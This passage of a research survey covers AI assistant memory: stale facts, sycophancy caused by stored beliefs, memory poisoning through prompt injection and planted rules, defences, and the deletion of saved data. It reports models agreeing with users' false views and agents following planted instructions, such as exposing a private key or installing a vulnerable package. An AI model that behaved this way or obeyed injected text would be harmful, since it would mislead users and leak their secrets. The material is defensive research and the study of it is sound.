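The first three columns give success rates during full reversal, and the last gives the share of correct answers. Appending was worse than no memory in all three reversal tests. On tools, overwriting did no better than appending, because the program saved only tools that had worked. When the old tool failed, the program had nothing to replace it with and kept trying it. The assistant would have a similar problem if the railway moved its notice to a new web address, because it would find that the old address no longer worked but wouldn't yet have a new one to save.

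Retiring can remove a bad entry before a replacement is available. TEPA, the researchers' system, counts how often later evidence supports a stored fact (*s*) and how often it conflicts with it (*f*), then estimates the fact's reliability as

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

TEPA retires a fact if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A fact with ten successes would need 25 conflicts to reach that point, which is far too slow, so TEPA also retires a fact if its recent success rate falls below 34%, once it has at least three outcomes. Most of TEPA's errors came just after a reversal, before enough conflicts had accumulated.

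Overwriting did as well as retiring in the last column because the new facts arrived as plain statements. The York delay also arrived as a plain statement, so the assistant could overwrite the old figure unless someone may need it later.

The success rate of 0.950 shows how quickly the rule adapts in a simple simulation, but is little evidence of how a language model would behave with the same notes. On preferences, a version of TEPA that also tested each new entry before using it did no better than no memory over the whole run (a difference of 0.002). It prevented the damage from old preferences but added no measurable benefit. The same check also improved overwriting, from 0.686 to 0.863 over all phases.

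TEPA also has to match facts about the same thing, so it gives each fact a label. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels, its success on the simulated tools fell from 0.950 to 0.777. On questions that required several facts, it scored 0.040, compared with 0.080 for appending. With a much longer history, it scored zero, compared with 0.350 for appending.

### When stored beliefs make a model too agreeable

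Even an accurate note can lead to a wrong answer. A note may correctly record what a user believes, but if the belief is false, the model may repeat it as fact. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model puts agreement with the user ahead of accuracy.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each one, they generated an earlier conversation in which the user expressed a view that would lead to the wrong answer. They then asked the question with no earlier conversation, with the whole conversation in context, or with notes from one of three commercial memory systems. These were GPT-5.2's results:

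| What the model had | Science, correct (%) | Science, switched (%) | Moral, correct (%) | Moral, switched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.9 | 1.3 | 94.8 | 1.0 |
| Whole conversation | 87.9 | 1.1 | 89.7 | 5.7 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7 | 3.5 | 55.7 | 41.2 |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3 | 2.6 | 62.3 | 34.3 |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7 | 3.7 | 78.6 | 18.1 |

"Switched" is the share of questions the model first answered correctly on its own but then answered in line with the user's mistaken view. Other models also became more agreeable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the whole conversation and 40.2% of the time with Mem0's notes. Mem0 did this with very little text, supplying an average of 1.3 memories, about 47 tokens in total, on the moral questions.

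The notes probably had more effect than the conversation because they left out what the assistant said. When the simulated assistant criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, the switching rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user then admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

The large effect on moral questions calls for some caution because, although the people who originally rated the scenarios strongly agreed, a model could reasonably treat a saved moral view as the standard the user wants it to apply. The science questions are a better measure of factual accuracy, and GPT-5.2 lost only about 2 points on them. Notes also helped when the user's view was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, leading the model to the right answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases and about 40% of science cases.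 On science, the whole conversation helped about as much as the notes did.

*PersistBench* (2026) includes cases where the notes describe the user as an expert and the model defers to the user's mistaken opinion. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model will confirm a memory it doesn't have. If the woman wrote, "As I told you last week, the hotel is already paid for," a model might agree even though its files contain nothing about a payment.

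Bensal and colleagues found that including the assistant's replies when extracting memories, or summarising the whole conversation, reduced sycophancy without worsening factual recall. In the York example, a note reading "The user thinks the direct train will be on time" could mislead the next session. A safer note would add that the assistant disagreed because the railway's notice reported a delay, and would include the notice's date and address.

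## How hostile text gets into a model's memory

A model can save something false by mistake or because someone tricks it. Suppose the assistant arranging the York trip opens a hotel comparison site. The owner of the Station Hotel has posted a review there that ends by telling AI assistants to recommend the Station Hotel, whatever the user asked for. This is prompt injection, which means putting text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

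The trick can work because the woman's request, the standing instructions and the review all reach the model as tokens in one context window. The harness can mark the review as a tool result, but that mark is also made of tokens. Whether the model obeys a sentence inside the review depends largely on how well it learned in training to tell data from commands.

Without memory, the review is in the model's context only during the session in which the model reads it. But a model that keeps memory files might write "The user prefers the Station Hotel" in `york_wedding.md`. A week later, it finds that line in its own file, beside the time of the wedding and the rule about approval. The line is in the model's own words, and nothing connects it to a stranger's review. Corrupting a model's memory in this way is called memory poisoning. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares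 the difference memory makes to the difference between web attacks that work only when a person opens a particular link and those that stay on a website and affect everyone who visits later.

Hostile text can be a false claim with no instruction in it. The review could falsely state that, of the hotels near the church, only the Station Hotel has a lift, and the model might save that as a useful fact.

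### Four stages that multiply

To succeed, an attack on memory has to pass four stages. The model must read the text, save it, recall it in a later session and act on it. If each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before, then

P(success) = P(read) × P(saved) × P(recalled) × P(acted on)

Suppose 1,000 people ask their assistants about hotels in York. The assistants open the page for 500 of them and save the false preference for 60% of those, or 300. They recall it later for half of the 300 and act on it for 40% of the remaining 150. The attack succeeds with 60 people:

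0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

This attack's success rate could accurately be reported as 60%, 40% or 6%, depending on the stage. Halving any of the four rates would halve the overall success rate, so a defence can be useful at any stage.

This calculation covers only one later session, but a model can load the same saved note in many. In the example, a saved note has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of affecting each later session. If the sessions are independent, the chance that it affects at least one of ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The true figure would be lower, because a note that fails once will probably fail again for the same reason.

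The experiments below start by giving the model hostile text or putting it directly into its memory, so they don't measure how often people's assistants come across hostile pages.

### Six models and 700 documents

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models would save, recall and use false memories. Each of the 700 tests paired a realistic document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with something false for the model to remember about the user. In 500 tests, the false memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave in conversation. In the other 200, it was meant to change how an agent used its tools. The simulated attacker controlled only the document and could not see the user's memory or take part in later sessions.

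The researchers looked for one reusable template that would work in many documents. One model wrote versions, and another examined the failures and suggested improvements. Separately, a model reworded the false memory to resemble questions the user might ask later, so that a similarity search would be more likely to find it.

They tested recall and use separately, on 400 of the false memories, so that even a model that had saved very few got a full test. In each new session, the document was absent and the false memory was mixed with harmless ones. The last two columns below cover agents working on tasks related to the false memory.

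| Model | Saved, false preference or belief (%) | Saved, agent action (%) | Recalled (%) | Acted on once recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the memories aimed at agents, and it often refused openly where other models just ignored the text. But when such a memory was already in its context, it acted on it 60% of the time. Its protection was mostly at the saving stage. (The paper's introduction calls the range of 60% to 89% a retrieval rate, but its results table gives it as the rate of use after retrieval.)

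Multiplying the last three columns gives about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.4. The researchers' own end-to-end estimates for related agent tasks range from 3.0% to 66.0%, so the product is too high for at least one model. On unrelated tasks, the models recalled the false memory only 13% to 18% of the time, and the end-to-end estimates were 5% or less.

The rates also depend on the harness. The table covers models that save memories themselves with a tool. When a separate program chose what to save after each conversation, Claude's rate for false preferences and beliefs fell to 13.6% and GPT-5.5's to 75.0%. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory in the style of Anthropic's or Google's products.

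A much simpler attack, a fake user review at the end of the document, produced false preferences and beliefs in 79.0% of tests with DeepSeek V4-Pro, 3.0% with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude. A carefully optimised attack was therefore necessary only for some models.

Finally, the researchers tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public web interfaces, using only attacks that had already worked in the main experiment. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The check confirms that the weakness exists in real products, but because of this selection it doesn't give a fair estimate of how often a new attack would succeed.

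### Text already in the files

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and colleagues skipped the saving stage and put hostile rules directly into an agent's files. They tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, in a workspace belonging to a fictional software engineer.

One rule, in the CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file that loads automatically, was to write code that prints the user's private key, a secret that proves the user's identity to other computers. Another, in a file of programming preferences, was to use an old software package with known security flaws. A third, in a file of general behaviour, was to recommend a particular credit card in any financial advice. The user then made an ordinary request that mentioned none of these. The table shows how often the agent followed the hostile rule in ten trials.

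| Model | Exposed the key (%) | Installed the package (%) | Recommended the card (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The two stronger models never exposed the key, but both usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement. With only ten trials, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 30%. GPT-5.2's 0% for the package is also misleading, because it accepted the rule as legitimate but left the installation to the user. It once copied the rule into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

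A model can refuse to follow a rule without removing it from the file. When the researchers ran two coding sessions with an unrelated one in between, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key both times, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. With the credit card rule, Opus typically warned the user and offered to delete the lines. Asking first is reasonable when the file belongs to the user, but it leaves the rule in place for a later session, which might run on a weaker model. In the same two-session test, Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. By the second session, the project already contained the harmful code, and the model followed the existing pattern.

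The Codex models more often deleted the rule about the key, and some wrote a new rule against exposing secrets. On average, hostile rules survived in 87% and 97% of sequences with the two Claude models and in 50% and 73% with the two GPT models. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its table gives these figures.)

In exploratory tests, Gadgil and colleagues also tried to get agents to write hostile outside text into these files, and found this difficult. *Hidden in Memory* reported saving rates of over 90%, but its attacks were optimised and targeted a store of facts about the user, which is probably easier to get a model to change than its instruction files. The failure of the fake review on GPT-5.4 and Claude suggests that the quality of the attack explains much of the difference.

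### Four routes into memory

An agent can save hostile text to memory without anyone telling it to. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four "write channels", which differ in what triggers the save and what determines the content.

Hostile text can get into memory through an explicit instruction, such as a line in a hotel review telling the assistant to remember something. It can also get in through a standing policy. If the harness tells the model to save anything useful, the model may save a false statement about the hotel's lift. A third route is compaction, if the harness keeps the summary in lasting memory. When several reviews repeat a claim, the model may treat it as important and include it in the summary. The fourth route is saving a finished task as a reusable procedure. An agent that has just booked a room might save its steps for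 next time, including one that a hostile page persuaded it to add.

To test these routes, Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench, with 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. After each attack, another model checks whether the false content is in memory. The agent then gets a question about a related subject in a new session, and the attack counts as successful at this stage if the agent's response reflects the false content. The success rate for this second stage therefore measures recall and use together.

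They ran the benchmark on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. These are the shares of attacks that each agent saved:

| Route | Type of attack | OpenClaw (%) | Hermes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Direct command | 18.3 | 42.7 |
| Explicit instruction | Command that waits for a likely reply from the user | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| Standing policy | False fact | 8.3 | 64.5 |
| Standing policy | False record of an earlier success | 31.7 | 73.3 |
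| Compaction | Repeated claim | 45.1 | 85.2 |
| Finished task | Harmful step in a procedure | not applicable | 58.3 |

On average, saved content affected the later session 17.4% of the time with OpenClaw and 64.7% with Hermes. Multiplying the rate at which content was saved by the rate at which it then affected the later session, for each type of attack, and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

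Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, the only model the researchers tested, so the large gap between the agents must come from their harnesses. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's model has to search for a memory before it can use one. But the percentages are weak evidence about agents that run on GPT or Claude. In *Hidden in Memory*, changing the model moved the saving rate for agent actions from 6.5% to 97.0%.

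MPBench also simplifies the reading stage. For email, Slack and web browsing, it supplies the hostile text in a labelled block next to the user's request, whereas a real agent would fetch it with a tool.

### When a planted note has little effect

A model can have a false memory in its context and still give the right answer. In a 2026 student project at Stanford University, a small model learned through reinforcement learning to write false memories for a financial assistant, such as a rent of $1,480 instead of $1,850. The software put the false memories directly into the assistant's memory. The false memory reached the assistant's context in 96.5% of 600 tests, but the assistant gave the false value in only 53 answers (8.8%).

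The students credit much of this resistance to the account records the assistant could see. Those records were available in about half of the tests, were incomplete, and never contained the explicit answer. The assistant gave the false value in 6.8% of tests with the records and 10.7% without them, a gap that could be due to chance. The user's profile and the correct memories, which were often in the context too, may have mattered more. In a separate test, the assistant used the false value in 5 of 18 answers when consulting its tools was optional and in 1 of 18 when it was required. The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are very small.

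Planted facts did far more damage in *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026). The paper tested Aegis, an open-source memory system made by the author's own company, on 120 questions from LongMemEval. For each question, a model wrote three short, false conversations in one attempt, with no hidden instructions. These conversations made up about 1.2% of the stored memories, yet accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. Some of the lost answers were refusals rather than repetitions of the falsehood.

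The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. Karunanidhi's false memories often outnumbered the one true fact, and they were worded so much like the question that one of them always ranked first. The model also had to answer from the retrieved memories alone, with no profile or account records to check them against. A planted note is probably most dangerous when memory is the model's only source.

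### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best evidence of attempts on real users comes from a report that Microsoft's security researchers published in February (Microsoft, 2026). Over 60 days, they examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to plant promotional memories. The companies were ordinary businesses in fields including finance, health and law. Free tools had made the method easy to copy.

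The links often sat behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked it to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. This attack differs from the hotel review because the request arrived as if the user had typed it, not as text on a page the model had read. A harness that treated web pages as untrusted but user messages as trusted would let it through.

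Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the request. It found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer worked. Microsoft also sells security products, and its report recommends one of them for finding these links. The prompts are still direct evidence, of a kind no laboratory test can provide, that companies want to influence what assistants remember.

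Attackers can also bypass the model by using another program to write to its memory files, so it makes no difference how carefully the model decides what to save. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk about malicious add-ons that altered agents' memory files, and a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package altered those of Claude Code. Anthropic has fixed the weakness that Cisco used.

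### Filters

One defence is to scan text for signs of an attack before the model saves it. Dash and colleagues tried four filters designed to counter prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the attacks on memory and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless text. It caught 84.4% of attacks that contained obvious signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning didn't help. Another filter, DataFilter, flagged more than half of the harmless examples.

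Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pieces of text are hostile. A filter with PromptArmor's rates would catch about 68 of them and wrongly flag 999 harmless ones, or roughly 15 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Filters do worst against plain false statements. Aegis's filter detected 83.2% of hidden instructions in one test, but it blocked none of Karunanidhi's 360 false memories. "You have 15 playlists" looks the same whether the right number is 15 or 20, so a filter can't check it without another source.

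*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested how much such defences interfere with normal use by running them on harmless conversations from LoCoMo. A filter that used a model to check each message before saving it blocked 0.4% of messages. Another filter checked memories after retrieval and withheld 2.2% of them, which affected 14.9% of the questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the withheld memories and found good reason to withhold only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question.

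Accuracy barely changed with the second filter (a gain of 0.6 points, 95% interval −2.6 to +3.8), because the assistant could usually answer without the missing memory. The test covered parts of only five conversations, so it could have missed a loss of one or two points. The filter also judged each short memory without seeing the question or the original message. Supplying both might prevent many of its mistakes but would use more tokens.

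### Separating outside text from instructions

A harness can also mark text that comes from outside and tell the model not to save memories because of anything in it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this and a detailed warning that an automated search had improved over many rounds. The figures are the share of false preferences and beliefs that each model saved. For the last column, the researchers let the attack adapt to the improved warning.

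| Model | No defence (%) | Marked text (%) | Improved warning (%) | Improved warning, adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 69.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 78.8 | 0.4 | 25.2 |

These are large reductions for a change that requires no new training. The results for Kimi and DeepSeek show why a defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows about it, since a warning that looks nearly perfect against the original attack may fail against one adapted to it.

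With the improved warning, the models still reliably saved memories when users asked them to. But much of the useful information in a memory file comes from outside text. The delay in the York notes came from the railway's website, and a strict rule against forming memories from such pages would have kept it out of the file. *Hidden in Memory* doesn't report how many useful facts of this kind the defences would lose.

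### Source labels

Instead of rejecting outside text, a system can save it with a label that records where it came from. Aegis gives each memory a trust value based on its source and adds it to the ranking. In simplified form,

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

The user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7, and untrusted outside text has 0. With Aegis's original weights for similarity (*w*ₛ = 0.60) and trust (*w*ₜ = 0.15), the user's conversations gain 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 points. An untrusted memory can make up for that if its similarity to the question is 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175 higher. Karunanidhi's false memories had a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the labels raised accuracy only from 30.0% to 31.7%.

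Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45. A false memory now needed an advantage of 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. But the new weights also excluded true information from outside. In a test with no false memories, where the evidence for each answer was labeled untrusted, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. The system didn't retrieve the right evidence for any of the 120 questions. For the York trip, these weights might have kept out both the hotel owner's review and the railway's notice.

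Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved text that can come from untrusted sources, which would still allow some, but hasn't built this. Tests of Bhowmik's source check measured no downside, but only because the test data marked every message as coming from the user, so the check had nothing to block.

Labels worked better in *Forget to Improve* (2026), which tested small models running on local devices. Scoring memories partly by source cut the success rate of planted entries from about 80% to zero. The method also penalised entries that contained instructions, as the planted ones did, so the result may not extend to false statements that contain no instructions. Some attacks succeeded again when the attacker forged the source.

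A model can also drop the source of a claim when it rewrites its notes. "A hotel review claims that the Station Hotel is the only one with a lift" can easily become "Only the Station Hotel has a lift." *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the harness keep a record of the source outside the text the model writes. Before a risky action, the harness would then check whether the memory's source has the authority to justify that action. Under this rule, a web page could inform the assistant's advice about hotels but could not authorise a payment.

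### Asking the user and checking the source

Gadgil and colleagues recommend that agents get explicit approval before they change important memory files. Gemini CLI's inbox of proposed notes already works this way, but neither *Bad Memory* nor the other studies here measured how many planted notes people would catch. The woman would probably reject "The user prefers the Station Hotel" because she knows her own preferences. She would have more trouble spotting a false claim about the hotel's lift. She might also stop reading the notes after approving dozens of harmless ones. The invented user in *Bad Memory* had told the agent never to ask before routine updates, because the questions were a nuisance.

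The assistant could check the claim about the lift before relying on it. The Stanford test in which the assistant had to use its tools slightly supports this, though checking takes at least one more tool call. For the train delay, reopening the source is enough, because the railway is the authority on its own trains. For the lift, reopening the source would only bring back the hotel owner's review, so the assistant would need to look at other hotels' websites. The assistant has to ask the woman what she prefers, because no website can confirm that.

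## Who can inspect, correct and delete what a model has saved

If the woman opens `york_wedding.md` and finds "The user prefers the Station Hotel", she can delete the line in a few seconds. She couldn't do this if the model had learned the preference in training, because training spreads what a model learns across billions of weights, and nobody can find a single fact among them and delete it. Researchers in machine unlearning try to remove the influence of particular training data.

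Whether users can open the files a model has saved depends on the product. Claude Code keeps its notes on the user's computer. With the memory tool, the assistant's developers control the storage, and Anthropic leaves it to them to protect the files. With Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for long-running agents, developers can read, edit and export the files through a programming interface or a website. With either the memory tool or Managed Agents, users can see their notes only if the developer builds a page that shows them.

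She might also have a lot to read. In *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a model wrote 967 notes and summaries from 2,795 messages in long conversations. At that rate, 3,000 messages would produce about 1,000 notes. Checking them at 20 seconds each would take more than five hours, which few people are likely to do for a travel assistant.

### Limits on what the model can reach and save

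The harness has to keep the model inside its memory folder. Searching the path for two dots is not enough, because `../` can be URL-encoded as `%2e%2e%2f`, which contains no dots. Anthropic advises developers to work out the full path first, then check that it is inside `/memories`.

Each user also needs a separate store, or one user's assistant could read another user's notes. In Managed Agents, the developer chooses the stores when a session starts and can't add or remove one during the session. The agent can write to a store unless the developer makes it read-only, so if the developer forgets this setting on a shared store, every session that uses the store can change it.

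Anthropic says Claude "usually refuses" to save sensitive information and recommends that developers add their own filter for stronger protection. A filter can recognise a card number by its format, but health information often has no fixed format, as in "My uncle has Parkinson's, so he needs a room near the lift". A filter strict enough to remove all health information would also remove a nut allergy that the user wants the assistant to remember. Developers can instead tell the model to save only what is relevant to a topic, but it could still save the uncle's illness because that is relevant to choosing his room.

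Anthropic suggests periodically deleting files that nobody has accessed for a long time. Under this rule, a file that the model opens every week will never expire, even if its facts are years old. The rule might also delete instructions that are needed only in rare emergencies. For the York trip, a fixed deletion date soon after the wedding would work better.

### Version history, rollback and redaction

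Every change to a memory in Managed Agents creates a separate record called a version. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a field identifying who made the change, and Anthropic says developers can tell which agent and session a memory came from. If a hostile review had changed the York file, a developer could look for the session where the false preference first appeared and read what the agent had opened just before.

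The developer could then roll the file back. The service has no restore command, so the developer retrieves the earlier version and saves its text as a new version. This works even after someone has deleted the file, provided the service still has the earlier version. But rollback changes only the file, so if the agent has already paid for a room at the Station Hotel, someone still has to cancel the booking.

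Old versions of a file are useful for repairing it but can contain information people want deleted. Redaction removes the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed the file and when. Developers can't redact the current version, so they first have to save a new version or delete the file.

### One deletion request

Suppose the woman's assistant runs on Managed Agents and has saved the sentence about her uncle's illness. After the wedding, she asks the developer to delete it. The developer has to deal with several copies:

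| Copy | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Memory file | Delete the sentence or the whole file |
| Earlier versions of the file | Redact every version that contains the sentence |
| Log of the session | Delete the transcript |
| Summaries and merged notes | Find and correct each one, then redact its earlier versions |
| Exports and backups | Delete them, or wait until newer backups replace them |

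A file's versions belong to the store, so they survive when the developer deletes the file. Anthropic keeps each version for at least 30 days and says it "might" delete older ones, but it keeps the recent versions of an existing file for as long as the file exists. If the developer only edits the sentence out, the earlier text could therefore remain for months.

The transcript contains the sentence in the woman's original message, in the tool call that wrote the note, and in the result of each tool call that read it back. Transcripts remain stored until the developer deletes them.

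Summaries are harder to trace. Anthropic offers a "dreaming" session that merges notes into a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so the mention of the illness could now be in both. The developer may also have exported old versions to keep them for longer than 30 days. Deleting a store removes all its files and versions, which is a good reason to give each user a separate one, but transcripts and exported copies have to be dealt with separately.

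Ameur and colleagues read the code of version 2.2.1 of the memory system Mem0 and found a second, unencrypted database that stores the raw messages and the history of each memory. When a user deletes a memory, Mem0 writes its old text into that history. Anthropic's version history also keeps deleted text, but Anthropic documents this and provides a way to redact the text.

Other systems may have more copies. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists search indexes, general lessons, shared stores and audit records among the places where traces of a single item can remain.

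### What a model can recover after deletion

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested whether a model would reveal a deleted secret from a summary that survived the deletion. They gave an agent an invented code, built a summary of its memory, and deleted the original record. A second agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. When asked one direct question, the first agent, which ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, gave the deleted code in about two thirds of cases, while the second agent never gave it.

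The summary repeated the original records word for word, so the code was certain to survive in it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary summary retains a secret, but it shows that a model will readily disclose what a deletion missed. The true rate of disclosure may be higher, because the scoring marked some replies as failures for giving the code in the wrong format. In another test, only the code's parts and a rule for combining them remained, yet three small models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

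Recovery fell to zero when the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted record. This required a complete list of each summary's sources, which a model writing free text in a file may not keep.

Deleting every statement of a fact may still leave indirect evidence of it. The developer could remove each mention of Parkinson's and leave notes about the uncle's appointment with a neurologist, the tablets he takes every few hours, and his trouble with small buttons. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into conversations that covered one to three months, with indirect evidence for each secret spread across other messages. They then deleted the message that stated each secret and everything derived from that message.

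After the first deletion, the assistant in one memory system could identify between 57% and 60% of secrets by searching its memory, down from over 90%. But when the researchers gave the same models all the surviving evidence directly, the models identified 85% to 99% of the secrets across all five systems. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a model from twenty candidates, still left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable. Three well-chosen deletions would have been enough on average, but the search for candidates often missed the right messages.

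Zhang and colleagues planted evidence for every secret and gathered it for the model, so these figures are closer to what a determined investigator could infer than to what an assistant would say in conversation. They also show why the woman shouldn't test a deletion by asking the assistant what it knows about her uncle. The assistant may miss evidence that is still there.

### Destroying the key instead of finding every copy

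A system can also delete notes by encrypting every note it stores and destroying the key when someone asks for deletion. This makes all copies unreadable, including those in backups. If each note has its own key, however, destroying the key to a saved message leaves a summary of it readable, because the summary has a different key.

Ameur and colleagues solve this by calculating each note's key from the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote the note. If someone destroyed the key to the message about the uncle, nobody would be able to read any note the model wrote with that message in view. They planted 71 secrets in ten conversations and gave an attacker all the stored files and the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own key, and none with the linked keys.

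The method also destroys notes that have nothing to do with the secret. If a note draws on *f* messages and users delete each message with probability *p*, the chance that the note survives is

(1 − *p*)^*f*

Suppose users delete 1% of messages. A note based on four messages remains only if all four do, which has probability 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, so about 4% are lost. For a summary based on 100 messages, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so about 63% are lost. The measured losses were 3.8% for notes based on four messages and 73.0% for summaries of whole sessions, which also drew on earlier summaries and so depended on more than 100 messages. The model can rewrite the lost notes from the remaining messages, but it has to run again for each affected session.

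Linked keys can't help if the woman mentioned the illness in two messages and asks to delete only one, or if someone copied the decrypted text elsewhere before her request.

### How little research covers deletion

*AfterDeleteBench*, *MemCut* and *Forget the Lineage* all date from October or November 2026. In June, the survey *Always-On Agents* had classified 435 works, mostly recent research on agents, by what they do with stored information. The same work can count in several rows.

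| Operation | Works | Share of 435 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62 |
| Writing | 200 | 46 |
| Auditing | 88 | 20 |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15 |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6 |

The survey presents these counts as rough estimates, not a census of the field. But it included an especially thorough search for work on deletion, rollback and permissions, which should have made the gap look smaller. A second person classified a sample of 236 works without seeing the first results, and the two classifications agreed well on these categories (a score of 0.82). The gap is narrowing. Among works from 2023, 12% covered forgetting, auditing or rollback, compared with 46% of those from 2026.

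Even among the 66 works on forgetting, not all deal with a request like the woman's. The most common approach ranks old memories lower so that they gradually stop appearing, but leaves the text in storage. The 27 works on rollback likewise cover both restoring a stored fact and reversing a payment, which is much harder. None of the 435 works reports how well a system recovered after its memory became corrupted, or what resources the recovery took.

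### Notes that leave through a tool

Storing each customer's notes separately prevents other customers from reading them, but the assistant can still pass them to outside services. Assistants often include saved details in tool calls. When requesting a medical appointment, for example, an assistant might send the patient's condition to the clinic's software, whether or not the user meant to share it.

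In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how a dishonest tool provider could extract an agent's saved memories. Each simulated agent had a private memory of 200 records and access to outside tools, one of which was malicious. The malicious tool's replies manipulated the agent into retrieving its memories and sending them back to the tool. The tool obtained 80.0% of the records from an agent running GPT-5-mini when there was no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47.0% when it was used only 20 times.

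Two other models lost 75.5% and 69.0% of their records in the unlimited test. With GPT-5-mini, the loss fell to 55.0% under a memory system that summarised records and controlled retrieval more strictly.

The researchers built these agents themselves, so the figures don't measure how often commercial assistants leak. Their harness retrieved memories automatically, based on the text that had just arrived. An agent that has to open a named file with a tool call may be harder to exploit, though the study's main tests don't cover that design. Filters and expiry dates would limit the damage with either design, because a tool can't collect a diagnosis that the assistant never saved or has already deleted.

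### What data-protection authorities have said

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Regulators have only recently begun to explain how this applies to an assistant's memory.

In June 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) committed to working with industry to examine the data-protection implications of AI agents, and published a report on January 8, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A summary on the legal site Mondaq lists concerns that agents may make it harder for people to exercise their rights over their data and that a mistake held in memory can affect accuracy on a large scale. The ICO describes such reports as its early thinking, not as guidance or formal expectations.

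Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, was more specific a month later. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, it says organisations must separate agents' memories by user and by purpose, strictly limit how long they keep data, and design memory so that people can see, correct and erase what it holds about them. Under the separation by purpose, an assistant that saved the uncle's illness to choose a hotel room shouldn't bring it up when the woman later asks about life insurance.

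Another law firm, Linklaters, adds that organisations need to know where personal data is, including in memories and in logs that outside companies hold. It also reports the AEPD's view that prompts can be personal data. The woman's developer would therefore have to deal with the transcript as well as the memory file, because the transcript contains her original message. However, the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is an introduction to these issues and does not assess whether any particular use of agents complies with the law.

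The uncle is in a weaker position than his niece because he has never used the assistant and may not know that there is data about him to erase.

### Notes and reasoning traces as evidence

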